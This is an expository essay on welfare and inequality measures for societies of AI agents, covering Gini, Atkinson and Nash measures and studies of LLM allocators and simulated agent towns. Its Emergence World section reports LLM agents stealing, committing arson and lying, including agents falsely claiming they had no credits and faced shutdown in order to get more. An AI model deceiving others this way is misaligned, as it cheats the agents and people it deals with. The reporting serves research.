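| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

With no tolerance, both players defect and total welfare is 0.4. If a coin toss decides which player cooperates while the other defects, each gets 0.5 on average, but a player who always defected would get 0.6. Tolerating this possible gain of 0.1 raises the total from 0.4 to 1.0. Mutual cooperation raises it to 1.2, but each player could then gain 0.4 by defecting. The last 0.2 of welfare therefore requires 0.3 more tolerance, three times as much as the first 0.6 required.

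Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier always has this shape, with each increase in tolerance adding no more to total welfare than an earlier increase of the same size. The frontier is flat in a stag hunt because the best outcome is already an equilibrium. They also prove that when payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the best total is positive, a tolerance of ε is enough to reach at least a fraction ε of that total. They call this fraction a price of stability, although they put the equilibrium total in the numerator.

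The figure of 0.1 depends on when an agent can back out. Before the coin toss, an agent that plans to defect whatever happens gains 0.1 on average. After the toss, the agent that must cooperate will get 0 if it does and 0.2 if it defects. To keep the plan in place, an operator would need a fine of 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Either fine may be worthwhile for an extra 0.6 of welfare, but without one, an agent built to look for gains will probably defect.

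### The problem of units

Every measure so far assumes that all agents' payoffs are in the same units. Suppose two agents must agree on plan X or plan Y and get nothing if they disagree. Plan X gives them 9 and 1, and plan Y gives them 4 and 4. Agreeing on either plan is an equilibrium. Now suppose the second agent's designer multiplies that agent's rewards by ten.

| | Total under plan X | Total under plan Y |
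|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Second agent's reward × 10 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 4 + 40 = 44 |

The second agent still prefers the same options by the same proportions, so every equilibrium of the game is unchanged, but the ranking by total welfare has reversed. Piliouras and colleagues note that separate multipliers of this kind preserve all the equilibria, though they can change the path that learning agents take. This is a practical problem for AI agents, because a designer may have had no particular reason to give an agent 100 points for a success instead of 10.

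Adding a constant also distorts the price of anarchy. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a stretch of road which every driver must use changes the ratio without changing anyone's choices. If Pigou's drivers all need an hour to reach the fork, the average trip takes 2 hours at the equilibrium and 1.75 hours at the optimum, and the price of anarchy drops from 1.33 to 1.14. Welfare efficiency stays at 0 at the equilibrium, because the equilibrium average is the worst that the two roads allow, with or without the extra hour. But multiplying one agent's reward by a constant can still distort welfare efficiency, as it can the sum.

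Shilov and colleagues recommend multiplying the agents' gains instead of adding them when the units are not comparable. Multiplying one agent's gain by ten then multiplies every outcome's score by ten, which doesn't change the ranking. The gains must be measured from a baseline for each agent, and they use the cost at which a traveller would stay at home. In a toy network with two travellers, a toll looks harmful by the sum, raising the price of anarchy from 1.055 to 1.086, but helpful by the product, lowering it from 1.134 to 1.057. The product is a different standard of welfare, so someone who believes in the total can't adopt it just to avoid the problem of units. It favours plan Y over plan X under both sets of rewards, by 16 to 9 and then by 160 to 90, because multiplying favours even splits.

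### Harsanyi's defence of the sum

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took for granted that payoffs should be added, and it was the economist John Harsanyi who argued for it. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi asks what you would choose for a society if you had an equal chance of being put in the place of any of its members. A rational chooser under uncertainty maximises expected utility, which here is the average utility of all the members. For a fixed number of members, the average and the sum rank outcomes identically. Under the original rewards, someone with an even chance of being either agent would expect 5 from plan X and 4 from plan Y, and so would choose X.

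Harsanyi also derived the sum from three assumptions: each individual chooses rationally among risky prospects, society's ranking of those prospects is rational in the same sense, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. If these hold, society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares this to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count for more.

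Neither argument solves the problem of units. After the second agent's reward goes up tenfold, the impartial chooser would expect 9.5 from plan X and 22 from plan Y, and would switch to Y. In the weighted sum, cutting that agent's weight to a tenth would cancel the change, but the assumptions don't fix the weights. A person's choices among gambles show how strongly they prefer one thing to another, but not whether their preferences are stronger than someone else's. It is also debatable whether utilities inferred from gambles measure how well off someone is.

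Harsanyi thought that the weights could have an objective basis if one knew enough about the individuals. That is a reasonable hope for people, who share much of their psychology. It's harder to see what knowledge would help set the weights for two programs whose designers each picked a reward scale for convenience.

### Finding a common unit

Defenders of the total can reply that adding raw rewards is unnecessary, because they can add something that has the same unit for every agent, such as money, completed tasks or ratings from the agents' principals.

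Money is the natural common scale for agents that trade or set prices. If two sellers' programs report profit in dollars, multiplying one of the figures by ten would make it wrong. Shilov and colleagues also give currency as an example of a common scale, and with such a scale they allow adding up welfare as one of the rules. But a dollar can matter far more to a poor principal than to a rich one. Shilov and colleagues add that travellers care about comfort, crowding and safety, which are hard to price.

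Counting tasks works well in the server experiment, where each job needed one successful request. It works less well if one job belongs to a hospital and another to a newsletter, because someone then has to decide how many newsletter jobs a hospital job is worth. That raises the question of weights again.

Ratings can capture things that profits and task counts miss. A principal might give 3 out of 10 to a cheap flight that leaves at four in the morning. But people use rating scales differently, and a principal who knows that ratings will decide the outcome has a reason to exaggerate.

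If a platform hosts agents from many firms and adds up their raw rewards, any firm can change which outcome ranks first by rescaling its own agent's rewards. A common unit reduces this problem to judgments that people can state and argue about, such as how much a dollar or a job should count. Defenders of the total can make those judgments before they see the results, so that nobody picks a unit to favour a particular outcome.

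## The case for weighing who gets what

Even when payoffs are measured in a common unit, their total does not depend on who gets what. In society B, four agents get 25, 5, 5 and 5, while in society C, each of four agents gets 6. B has the higher total, 40 against 24, but three of its four agents would be better off in C. This comparison assumes for now that the payoffs measure how well off the agents' principals are.

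Someone who cares only about total well-being can still object to some inequalities. If the payoffs were dollars, and a dollar helps a poor principal more than a rich one, an even split of the same money would produce more well-being. People who think distribution matters in itself would care who gets what even if the payoffs measured well-being perfectly. Moving from C to B gives one principal 19 more and takes 1 from each of the other three, who get none of the gain. But this doesn't settle how large a gain to one principal would justify a small loss to the others, and the standard measures imply different answers.

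### Measuring inequality

The most common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which averages the gaps between agents and divides by twice the mean:

Gini = (sum of the gaps between all ordered pairs) / (2 × n² × mean)

In B, the richest agent has 20 more than each of the other three. Each of these gaps counts twice, once in each direction, so the sum is 120. With four agents and a mean of 10, the Gini is 120/320, or 0.375. In C it is 0. The highest possible value for n agents is (n − 1)/n, so the Gini for four agents can't exceed 0.75 even if one has everything.

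Many papers define the Gini with a graph instead. *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction* (Banerjee, 2025) uses the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. Under perfect equality the curve is a straight diagonal, and the Gini is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve. In B, the poorest three quarters hold 37.5% of the total, compared with 75% under equality.

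Economists usually require an inequality measure to meet two conditions. The first is the transfer principle, or Pigou-Dalton principle: measured inequality must fall whenever a richer agent gives something to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. If the richest agent in B gave 8 to one of the others, the payoffs would be 17, 13, 5 and 5, and the Gini would drop to 0.275. The second is scale invariance: multiplying every payoff by the same number must leave measured inequality unchanged. The Gini meets both conditions.

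*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* also describes a weaker requirement, unit consistency, under which converting rupees to dollars must not change which of two distributions is more unequal. The variance meets only this weaker requirement. Multiplying every society's payoffs by ten would raise B's variance from 75 to 7,500, but it would also multiply every other society's variance by 100, so their ranking would stay the same.

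Scale invariance doesn't solve the problem of units, because it applies only when every agent's reward is multiplied by the same number. If a designer in B multiplied one poor agent's reward by five, the payoffs would be 25, 25, 5 and 5, and the Gini would fall to 0.333 even though nothing had changed for any of the agents.

Outcomes with the same Gini can also differ greatly at the bottom. If two agents have 17.5 each and two have 2.5 each, the total and the Gini are the same as in B, but the poorest agents have half as much.

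### Combining size and distribution

A Gini of 0 does not make C better than B, because the Gini doesn't measure how much there is to share. Comparing the two societies requires a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's welfare into one number reflecting both the total and its distribution.

Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, derived one of the simplest from a set of axioms:

Sen's index = mean × (1 − Gini)

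For B this is 10 × 0.625 = 6.25, and for C it is 6, so B wins narrowly. The index is also a weighted average in which the weights depend on rank. With four agents, the lowest payoff has a weight of 7/16, and the others have 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. (Formulas differ slightly for small groups. A version in Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025), *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, gives B a score of 7, with the same ranking.)

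Shilov and colleagues recommend the Nash product, which multiplies the agents' gains over a baseline, the amount each could get without an agreement. If the baseline is 0, the product is 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 for B and 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 for C. The choice of baseline can change which outcome ranks higher. If each agent could get 4 on its own, B would still have the higher product, at 21 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 21 against 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 for C. If each could get 4.5, C's product would be higher, at about 5.1 against 2.6.

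The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of measures in 1970 with an adjustable parameter for inequality aversion, ε. The starting point is the equally distributed equivalent, which is the payoff that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it:

equivalent = (average of payoff<sup>1 − ε</sup>)<sup>1/(1 − ε)</sup>

At ε = 0, the equivalent is the ordinary mean. At ε = 2, the average of 1/25, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5 is 0.16, so the equivalent is 1/0.16, or 6.25. Atkinson's inequality index is the fraction of the mean that an evaluator would give up for perfect equality, or 1 − equivalent/mean. For B at ε = 2, the index is 0.375, which happens to equal the Gini.

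The formula does not work at ε = 1, where Creedy (2019), in *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion*, gives the geometric mean as the equivalent. For four agents, this is the fourth root of the product of their payoffs. The Nash product with a baseline of 0 therefore ranks societies of the same size in the same order as Atkinson's equivalent does at ε = 1.

As ε grows, the equivalent approaches the lowest payoff. In the limit, the evaluator looks only at the worst-off agent and prefers whichever society has the higher minimum payoff. This rule is called maximin, and economists often call it Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls.

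| Measure | Society B | Society C | Better society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 24 | B |
| Gini (lower is more equal) | 0.375 | 0 | C |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 6.25 | 6 | B |
| Nash product | 3,125 | 1,296 | B |
| Atkinson equivalent, ε = 1 | 7.48 | 6 | B |
| Atkinson equivalent, ε = 2 | 6.25 | 6 | B |
| Atkinson equivalent, ε = 3 | 5.74 | 6 | C |
| Minimum | 5 | 6 | C |

Within Atkinson's family of measures, the verdict changes at an inequality aversion of about 2.38. No further fact about the eight agents could show whether the right value is above or below that number. Picking a measure is a moral choice because it sets how much a loss to a poor agent matters compared with a gain to a rich one.

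The measures also differ in ways that matter for AI agents, whose payoffs often have an arbitrary scale and zero point. No measure changes its ranking of two societies when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number, but most measures fail at least one of the tests below.

| Measure | Does every equalising transfer improve it? | Does its ranking survive a separate multiplier for each agent? | Does its ranking survive adding a constant to every payoff? |
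|---|---|---|---|
| Total | No | No | Yes |
| Gini | Yes | No | No |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Only if the baseline moves too |
| Atkinson equivalent, ε above 0 | Yes | Only at ε = 1 | No |
| Minimum | No | No | Yes |

Maximin fails the transfer test because a transfer may not reach all of the worst-off agents. After the richest agent in B gives away 8, two agents still have 5, so the minimum doesn't change.

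Adding a constant to every payoff can reverse the ranking Atkinson's measure gives, which is a serious problem. Suppose the designers give every agent in both societies 100 extra points for taking part. At ε = 3 the equivalent is now about 109 in B and 106 in C, so B ranks above C instead of below it. The 20-point gap between 105 and 125 is small in proportion to the payoffs. Sen's index rises by exactly 100 in both societies, so the margin between them stays at 0.25. A researcher who doesn't know what a payoff of zero means for an agent shouldn't put much trust in an Atkinson score or a Gini.

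### How much aversion to inequality?

Atkinson's inequality-aversion parameter is hard to interpret on its own, so economists often explain it with Arthur Okun's "leaky bucket" thought experiment. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) works through an example in which one family earns $45,000 and four earn $5,000 each. A tax would take $4,000 from the rich family for the poor ones, but some of the money would be lost in the transfer. Okun would have accepted a loss of up to 60%, which corresponds to a parameter value of about 0.43.

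In the move from B to C, the richest agent loses 19 and the other three gain 3 in total, so 84% of the transfer leaks away. An evaluator with an inequality aversion of 2 would tolerate a leak of up to 96% on a tiny transfer from an agent with 25 to an agent with 5. That evaluator would still reject the move to C, because as the gap narrows, each further unit taken hurts the rich agent more and each further unit received helps the poor agents less.

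Surveys don't settle which value to use, because the answer depends heavily on the question asked. Gaspar and colleagues report that studies usually find an aversion between 0.2 and 2, which would favour B. In one survey of 3,000 Finnish adults, fewer than 30% supported a transfer from top earners to bottom earners when half the money would be lost along the way, which suggests a median aversion below 0.5. When the same sample chose among hypothetical income distributions, most people picked the least unequal one, and the median aversion was 3 or more. The typical respondent would thus prefer B judging by the first question and C judging by the second.

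Rankings of real countries also depend on the parameter. Gaspar and colleagues ranked 139 countries by income, and 71 of them fell by at least two places when they replaced mean income with Atkinson's equivalent income at an inequality aversion of 2. In 2015, mean income was $24,128 in the United States and $18,495 in Sweden. At an aversion of 1.5, Sweden was ahead, with an equivalent income of $15,478 compared with $14,404 in the United States.

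The World Bank has in effect chosen an aversion of 2. Its measure of shared prosperity, described by Kraay and colleagues, is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to grow to reach $25 a day. With a reference level of 10 instead, the average factor is 1.6 in B and about 1.67 in C, so B is slightly better off. Changing the reference level doesn't affect the ranking. Kraay and colleagues favour the measure because it is sensitive to distribution and fairly easy to explain. Those are good reasons for a public institution to use it, but they don't show that an aversion of 2 is morally correct.

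Creedy recommends testing a range of values for inequality aversion, and shows that whether inequality has risen can depend on the value chosen. Suppose that in a list of eight incomes from 5 to 1,000, the lowest falls from 5 to 4 and the next rises from 10 to 15. Atkinson's index falls if aversion is below about 1.6 and rises if it is higher. For a society of agents, reporting the value at which the verdict changes is more informative than reporting a single score, because readers who disagree with the author's values can still use the finding that C wins only above 2.38.

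### The levelling-down objection

An outcome can be perfectly equal because everyone is equally poor. In the public goods game, universal defection gives each agent 1, with a Gini of 0. If three agents contribute and one free-rides, the payoffs are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the Gini is about 0.11. Every agent, including the three contributors, is better off than under universal defection, but a ranking by the Gini alone would put universal defection first.

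In philosophy, this problem arises for people who think inequality is bad in itself, whom Parfit (1991) called telic egalitarians in *Equality or priority*. If they are right, a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world where some are better off and others worse off. Most people find this hard to believe, particularly when levelling down benefits nobody. Parfit distinguished telic egalitarianism from deontic egalitarianism, which holds that inequality is unjust.

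Parfit's alternative was the priority view, or prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, and that inequality is not bad in itself. A prioritarian would rather give 1 unit to an agent with 5 than to an agent with 25, but would see nothing good in destroying 20 of the richer agent's units. Atkinson's equivalent fits this view well because it rises whenever any agent gains, by an amount that depends on how much that agent already has.

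Egalitarians have several replies. Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect, but this doesn't commit anyone to thinking it better overall. Someone can regret the inequality in B and still think that reducing everyone to 5 would be a terrible way to remove it. The survey article *Prioritarianism* (2014) describes another reply, by Tom Christiano. He argues that valuing an equal distribution of something implies that more of it is better than less. If he is right, a levelled-down world is not better even in purely egalitarian terms.

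Ingmar Persson and Campbell Brown argued that the levelling-down objection applies to prioritarianism as well as egalitarianism. The objection rests on the intuition that nothing can be better unless it is better for somebody. Temkin presents Persson's argument that both views are impersonal, meaning that they allow an outcome to be better in a way that isn't better for anyone. If the intuition counts against both views, it is no reason to give up equality for priority.

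A third view gives extra weight to people for being worse off than others. Buchak defends this view in *Relative Priority*, but denies both that inequality is bad in itself and that benefits matter more at lower absolute levels. Sen's index weights gains similarly. In a group of four, a small gain for the lowest agent counts seven times as much as the same gain for the highest, whether the two have 5 and 25 or 5 and 5.1. In Atkinson's equivalent, with inequality aversion set to 2, the lowest agent's gain counts 25 times as much in the first case but only 1.04 times in the second.

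The dispute rules out the Gini as a complete test of success, but not most of the alternatives. If the richest agent in B gained 1 more, the Gini would worsen from 0.375 to about 0.384, but Sen's index would improve from 6.25 to 6.31. The Nash product would also improve, as long as the other agents' gains were above 0. Maximin is a borderline case because it ranks B level with a society in which all four agents get 5, so it neither rewards the destruction of 20 units nor counts it as a loss. Breaking ties by comparing the next worst-off agents, and so on up to the richest, would fix this.

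### Inequality of what?

A Gini coefficient can measure how unequally any quantity is divided, so a high value is not always bad. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of LLM agents recommend songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Agents in some populations did not know what the others chose, while agents in other populations saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the titles listed either randomly or by popularity.

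Averaged over thirteen models, the Gini was 0.446 when agents chose independently, 0.706 when they saw the counts, and 0.794 when the most popular songs also came first. These figures measure how unevenly recommendations were spread across songs, so they aren't evidence of an unequal society. No agent became richer or poorer as a result, and there were no musicians to lose income because an AI music generator had made the songs. A Gini of 0 wouldn't be a sensible target either, because some lyrics may be better than others.

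The numbers are still useful as a sign of herding. Hashemi and colleagues compared the choices of the first thirty agents with those of all later agents. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, with the popular songs listed first, the correlation was 0.998. The correlation between a song's popularity in that setting and its popularity among independent agents was only 0.118. If real musicians earned money for each recommendation, the same Gini would describe their incomes, and the early agents' arbitrary choices would determine who got paid. The inequality would then affect the musicians' welfare, and it would be hard to justify by the quality of their songs.

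Even a Gini of wealth depends on the period over which wealth is measured. In a standard model that Banerjee simulates, 100 agents start with one unit of money each, and two agents at a time pool their money and split it at random. After a million trades the Gini is about 0.5, and it stays there, although no agent is more skilled or powerful than another. But agents keep moving between rich and poor, so over a long enough time each will have held about one unit on average, and the Gini of those averages would be close to 0. Whether the inequality is objectionable depends on whether a principal can survive the periods when its agent is poor.

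In the coin-toss plan for the prisoner's dilemma, the Gini also depends on whether it is calculated before or after the toss. Each player expects 0.5 beforehand, so the Gini of expected payoffs is 0, but afterwards one has 1 and the other has 0, so the Gini is 0.5. The result also depends on which agents are included. If the three poor agents in B died out and a researcher measured only the survivors, the Gini would be 0.

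### Language models as allocators

LLM agents may also decide who gets what. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested twenty language models as allocators. Each allocator assigned tasks to twelve recipients, smaller language models of varying ability with anonymous names. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. Shi and colleagues grouped them into 63 sequences of fifty so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a sequence. If a recipient failed a task, the allocator could pass it to another, up to a limit.

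The score has the same form as Sen's index:

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

The return is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them, which grows with the length of the recipients' outputs. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally tasks are distributed among recipients. Shi and colleagues count tasks because they treat each one as a job opportunity and therefore a benefit. An allocator that always picks the best recipients will get a high return but also a high Gini.

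The table compares some of the models with three simple rules. One rule gives each task to whichever recipient has had the fewest tasks so far, and another picks from the recipients with the highest return so far.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks first | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Highest return first | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
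| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 came first among the twenty models and GPT-5-High came last. Both simple rules that track results beat every model, and even random choice beat fifteen of them. Rank on Arena, a leaderboard of general chat ability, was a poor guide to performance here, since GPT-5-High was tied for second there and DeepSeek-V3-0324 was 25th. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

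The table only partly supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, favouring productivity over equality. The models distributed tasks much less equally than random choice would have. But a good utilitarian allocator would have got a high return in exchange, and the best return by any model was 69.46, a little over half of what the simple rule achieved. GPT-5-High did worse than DeepSeek-V3-0324 on both equality and return, so a different moral preference can't explain its low score.

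This seems to be partly because some models relied too much on reputation. At the start, each allocator saw a rating of every recipient's general ability. The models strongest on Arena tended to keep following those ratings, while DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-TurboS relied more on actual results. The models also kept only the three most recent turns, which may have disadvantaged them against rules that use running totals.

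The winner also depends on the formula. If the score used the square root of 1 − Gini, which gives less weight to equality, the highest-return rule would score about 61 and the fewest-tasks rule about 38 on the average figures in the table, reversing their order. Unlike Sen's index, which takes its mean and its Gini from the same payoffs, this score multiplies the group's return by how equally the tasks are shared. A language model gains nothing obvious from receiving another mathematics problem, and if the tasks were unpleasant chores, the recipients with the most tasks would be the worst off.

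Small changes to the prompt altered how the models allocated tasks. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation per decision, its fairness score (1 − Gini) fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. On average, promising a reward for equal distributions raised the fairness score by 0.08 and lowered the return by 7.28, while threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised the score by the same amount and lowered the return by 6.26. Appeals to evidence raised the fairness score by 0.03, and appeals to fairness as a value raised it by 0.02.

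Individual models sometimes changed much more. Under the threat of a penalty, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness score rose from 0.49 to about 0.72, and its return fell by about a quarter. An operator who uses such a model to assign work therefore chooses a distribution when writing the prompt, even if the prompt never mentions fairness.

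## The case for several indicators at once

An evaluator who uses any social welfare function to compare two societies must first decide how much total welfare to trade for equality. Evaluators can avoid this decision by reporting several indicators without combining them. People who favour this approach think any single score leaves out something a reasonable person would want to know, such as whether the agents got rich by attacking one another.

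### Four measures for a shared orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* is an early example among reinforcement learners. Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind had agents collect apples on a map. An apple is more likely to grow back when other apples are nearby, and cannot grow back when there are none, so an area picked clean stays empty until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

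Perolat and colleagues described each group with four measures:

efficiency = apples collected by all agents / number of steps

equality = 1 − Gini coefficient of the agents' totals

sustainability = average step at which an agent collects its apples, averaged over agents

peace = (agents × steps − steps spent in time-out) / steps

Peace is the average number of agents in play. The table shows the measures for four invented groups, each with two agents that play for 100 steps.

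| What the two agents do | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each collects 10 apples, spread over the game | 0.2 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Each collects 10 apples in the first 20 steps | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| One collects 19 and the other 1, spread over the game | 0.2 | 0.55 | 50 | 2 |
| Each collects 10, spread over the game, but spends half of it in time-out | 0.2 | 1 | 50 | 1 |

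Efficiency is the same in every row. Each of the other three measures identifies one group that most people would judge worse than the first group.

The measures also diverged while the real agents were learning. For about the first 900 games they wandered at random, picking whatever apples they came across. The orchard stayed healthy, and efficiency was near its peak. Then they got better at finding apples and began to strip the map about halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about game 1,500, they learned to shoot rivals. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were picking at any one time.

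Efficiency alone would not reveal how the agents' behavior changed during training. The score was almost the same at the beginning, when agents mostly left one another alone, as at the end, when they prospered by keeping one another out of the game. Measuring equality revealed a different problem. On maps whose regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. On one such map, where one region was richer than the others, no other agent ever caught up.

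Later papers also used several indicators, but chose different ones, even for the same games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, kept efficiency, equality and sustainability but dropped peace. For a game in which agents must clean a river before apples will grow, they added the amount of waste removed. They also reported apples eaten separately from total reward. This mattered in their orchard game, where agents that disliked falling behind fined those that took too much. The apples lasted, but each fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, together the value of 51 apples, so fines destroyed much of the gain. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used the same two games but based their main comparison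 on only collective reward and equity.

### Emergence World

A much longer list comes from the start-up Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than forty locations, real New York weather, news and internet access. Ten LLM agents live there for 15 days. Each has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and can use more than 120 tools for things like talking, writing and voting.

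An agent starts with three credits and an energy level that keeps falling. Recharging costs credits, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. To earn credits, agents periodically present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. At the town hall, agents can change the constitution, create a new agent or delete an existing one if 70% of them agree.

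Akkil and colleagues ran five such worlds and varied only the language model. In each of four worlds, all ten agents ran on one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The eleven indicators cover population, crime, voting, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, constitutional change, dishonesty and the invention of tools. The table gives the indicators that apply to all five worlds.

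| | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Crimes (punches, thefts, arson) | 0 | 683 | 352 | 183 | 2 |
| Verified deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88% | 94% | 100% | 65% | 24% |
| Standard tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 77% | 82% | 56% | 21% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 | 18 | 12 |
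| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| New tools | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The crime totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. The figure of 352 comes from Emergence AI's blog post *EMERGENCE WORLD* and is uncertain, because a breakdown by agent that Akkil and colleagues give for the mixed world adds up to only 237.

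The table's eight rows rank the worlds in six different orders. The Claude and Gemini worlds tie for first on survival, but crimes in the Gemini world kept rising until the end. The GPT-5-mini world ranks second best on crime, although its agents neglected their own survival and all died within a week. The mixed world lost seven of its ten agents and still came first for places visited, tools used and public posts, which measure how active a society is.

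The Claude world had no recorded crimes but the most verified deceptions. Typically, an agent said that it had no credits left, would soon shut down and needed one, while the credit ledger showed that it still had some. The town's rules banned deception as well as violence, theft and arson. The crime count was zero because it covered only offences that had their own tool, and lies were listed separately.

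The lead in deception is less secure than the lead in survival. Another language model flagged suspicious actions, and Akkil and colleagues checked the flags against the ledger and other records. They counted a lie told to five agents as five deceptions, and the 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Eleven of the 29 were part of openly declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see who would believe them. Akkil and colleagues excluded these, leaving 18. In the mixed world, they could neither confirm nor rule out nine further flags. If all nine were lies, that world would have had 21 deceptions, more than the Claude world's 18.

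### Thresholds and counts

For some indicators, Akkil and colleagues also set values they regard as healthy. The next table compares these values with those from the three worlds that had survivors.

| | Healthy value | Claude | Gemini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 55–85% | 98% | within the band | near 55% |
| Declared relationships, as a share of those possible | above 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
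| Relationship types in use, as a share of 20 | above 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Evenness across those types | above 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Gini of credits | below 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Credits given to others, per agent per day | above 1 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 |

The Claude world meets none of the six thresholds. The Gemini world, with 683 crimes, meets three, and the mixed world, with seven dead, meets at least three. Akkil and colleagues explain how they interpret each value but offer no evidence that societies that meet the thresholds fare better. Until someone provides that evidence, these results give more reason to doubt the thresholds than to doubt the Claude world.

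The voting band shows how a threshold can mislead. Akkil and colleagues call anything above 85% approval rubber-stamping. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or about 5.7 per proposal. A proposal needed the support of seven agents, including the proposer, so it passed once six others had voted for it, and agents that might have objected later never got to vote. Even if every proposal had passed with one vote against it, 6/7 or about 86% of the votes would have been in favour, still above the threshold. The actual figure of 98% in favour suggests very little dissent, especially as the prompt told agents not to vote for everything. But the Gemini world, where voters rejected 27% of 26 proposals according to Gizmodo, had the most crime of the five, so "healthy" voting evidently didn't keep order.

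A running total of crimes is flawed in a different way, because it favours societies that die early. The Gemini world had ten agents living for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, which gives about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The Grok agents all died within four days, so they had at most 40 agent-days and a rate of at least 4.6. The two worlds were about equally violent while their agents were alive. Dividing by agent-days also nearly removes the gap in deception between Claude, at 0.12 per agent per day, and Grok, at 0.10 or more.

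Deaths may also explain why crime in the mixed world levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime had reached saturation or that the population had begun to restrain itself. Emergence AI links the levelling-off to the deaths of seven agents, which is a simpler explanation.

The mixed world is the best argument for measuring societies as well as models, because tests of each model on its own would not have predicted what happened there. Five of its ten agents ran on Claude or Gemini, the two models that kept everyone alive in their own worlds, but only three of the ten survived. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves and in 0.4% in the mixed world. Kade, a Claude agent that had broken no rules in the Claude world, threatened a Gemini agent and stole from it twice after that agent burned down Kade's home.

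Each world's figures come from a single run. Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each set-up several times with the same broad result, but the numbers varied, so a difference such as 0.48 against 0.51 in the Gini should not be treated as meaningful. They chose cheaper models, so the results do not show how each company's best model would behave. The crime count is also partly a test of how a model handles mixed instructions, because the prompt listed punching others as a way to gain influence, which agents needed to maintain, and then said that violence was criminal.

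### Counting the dead

The Gini coefficients in the second table cover survivors only, and this flatters the mixed world. A correction is easy to derive. Suppose k of n agents survive, with total wealth W and a Gini of G among themselves. By the definition of the Gini, the gaps between all ordered pairs of survivors add up to 2kWG. Now include the n − k dead agents with zero credits each. The gaps between one dead agent and all the survivors add up to W in each direction, so the dead add 2(n − k)W. The new Gini is the sum of all the gaps divided by 2nW:

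corrected Gini = (kG + n − k) / n = 1 − (k/n)(1 − G)

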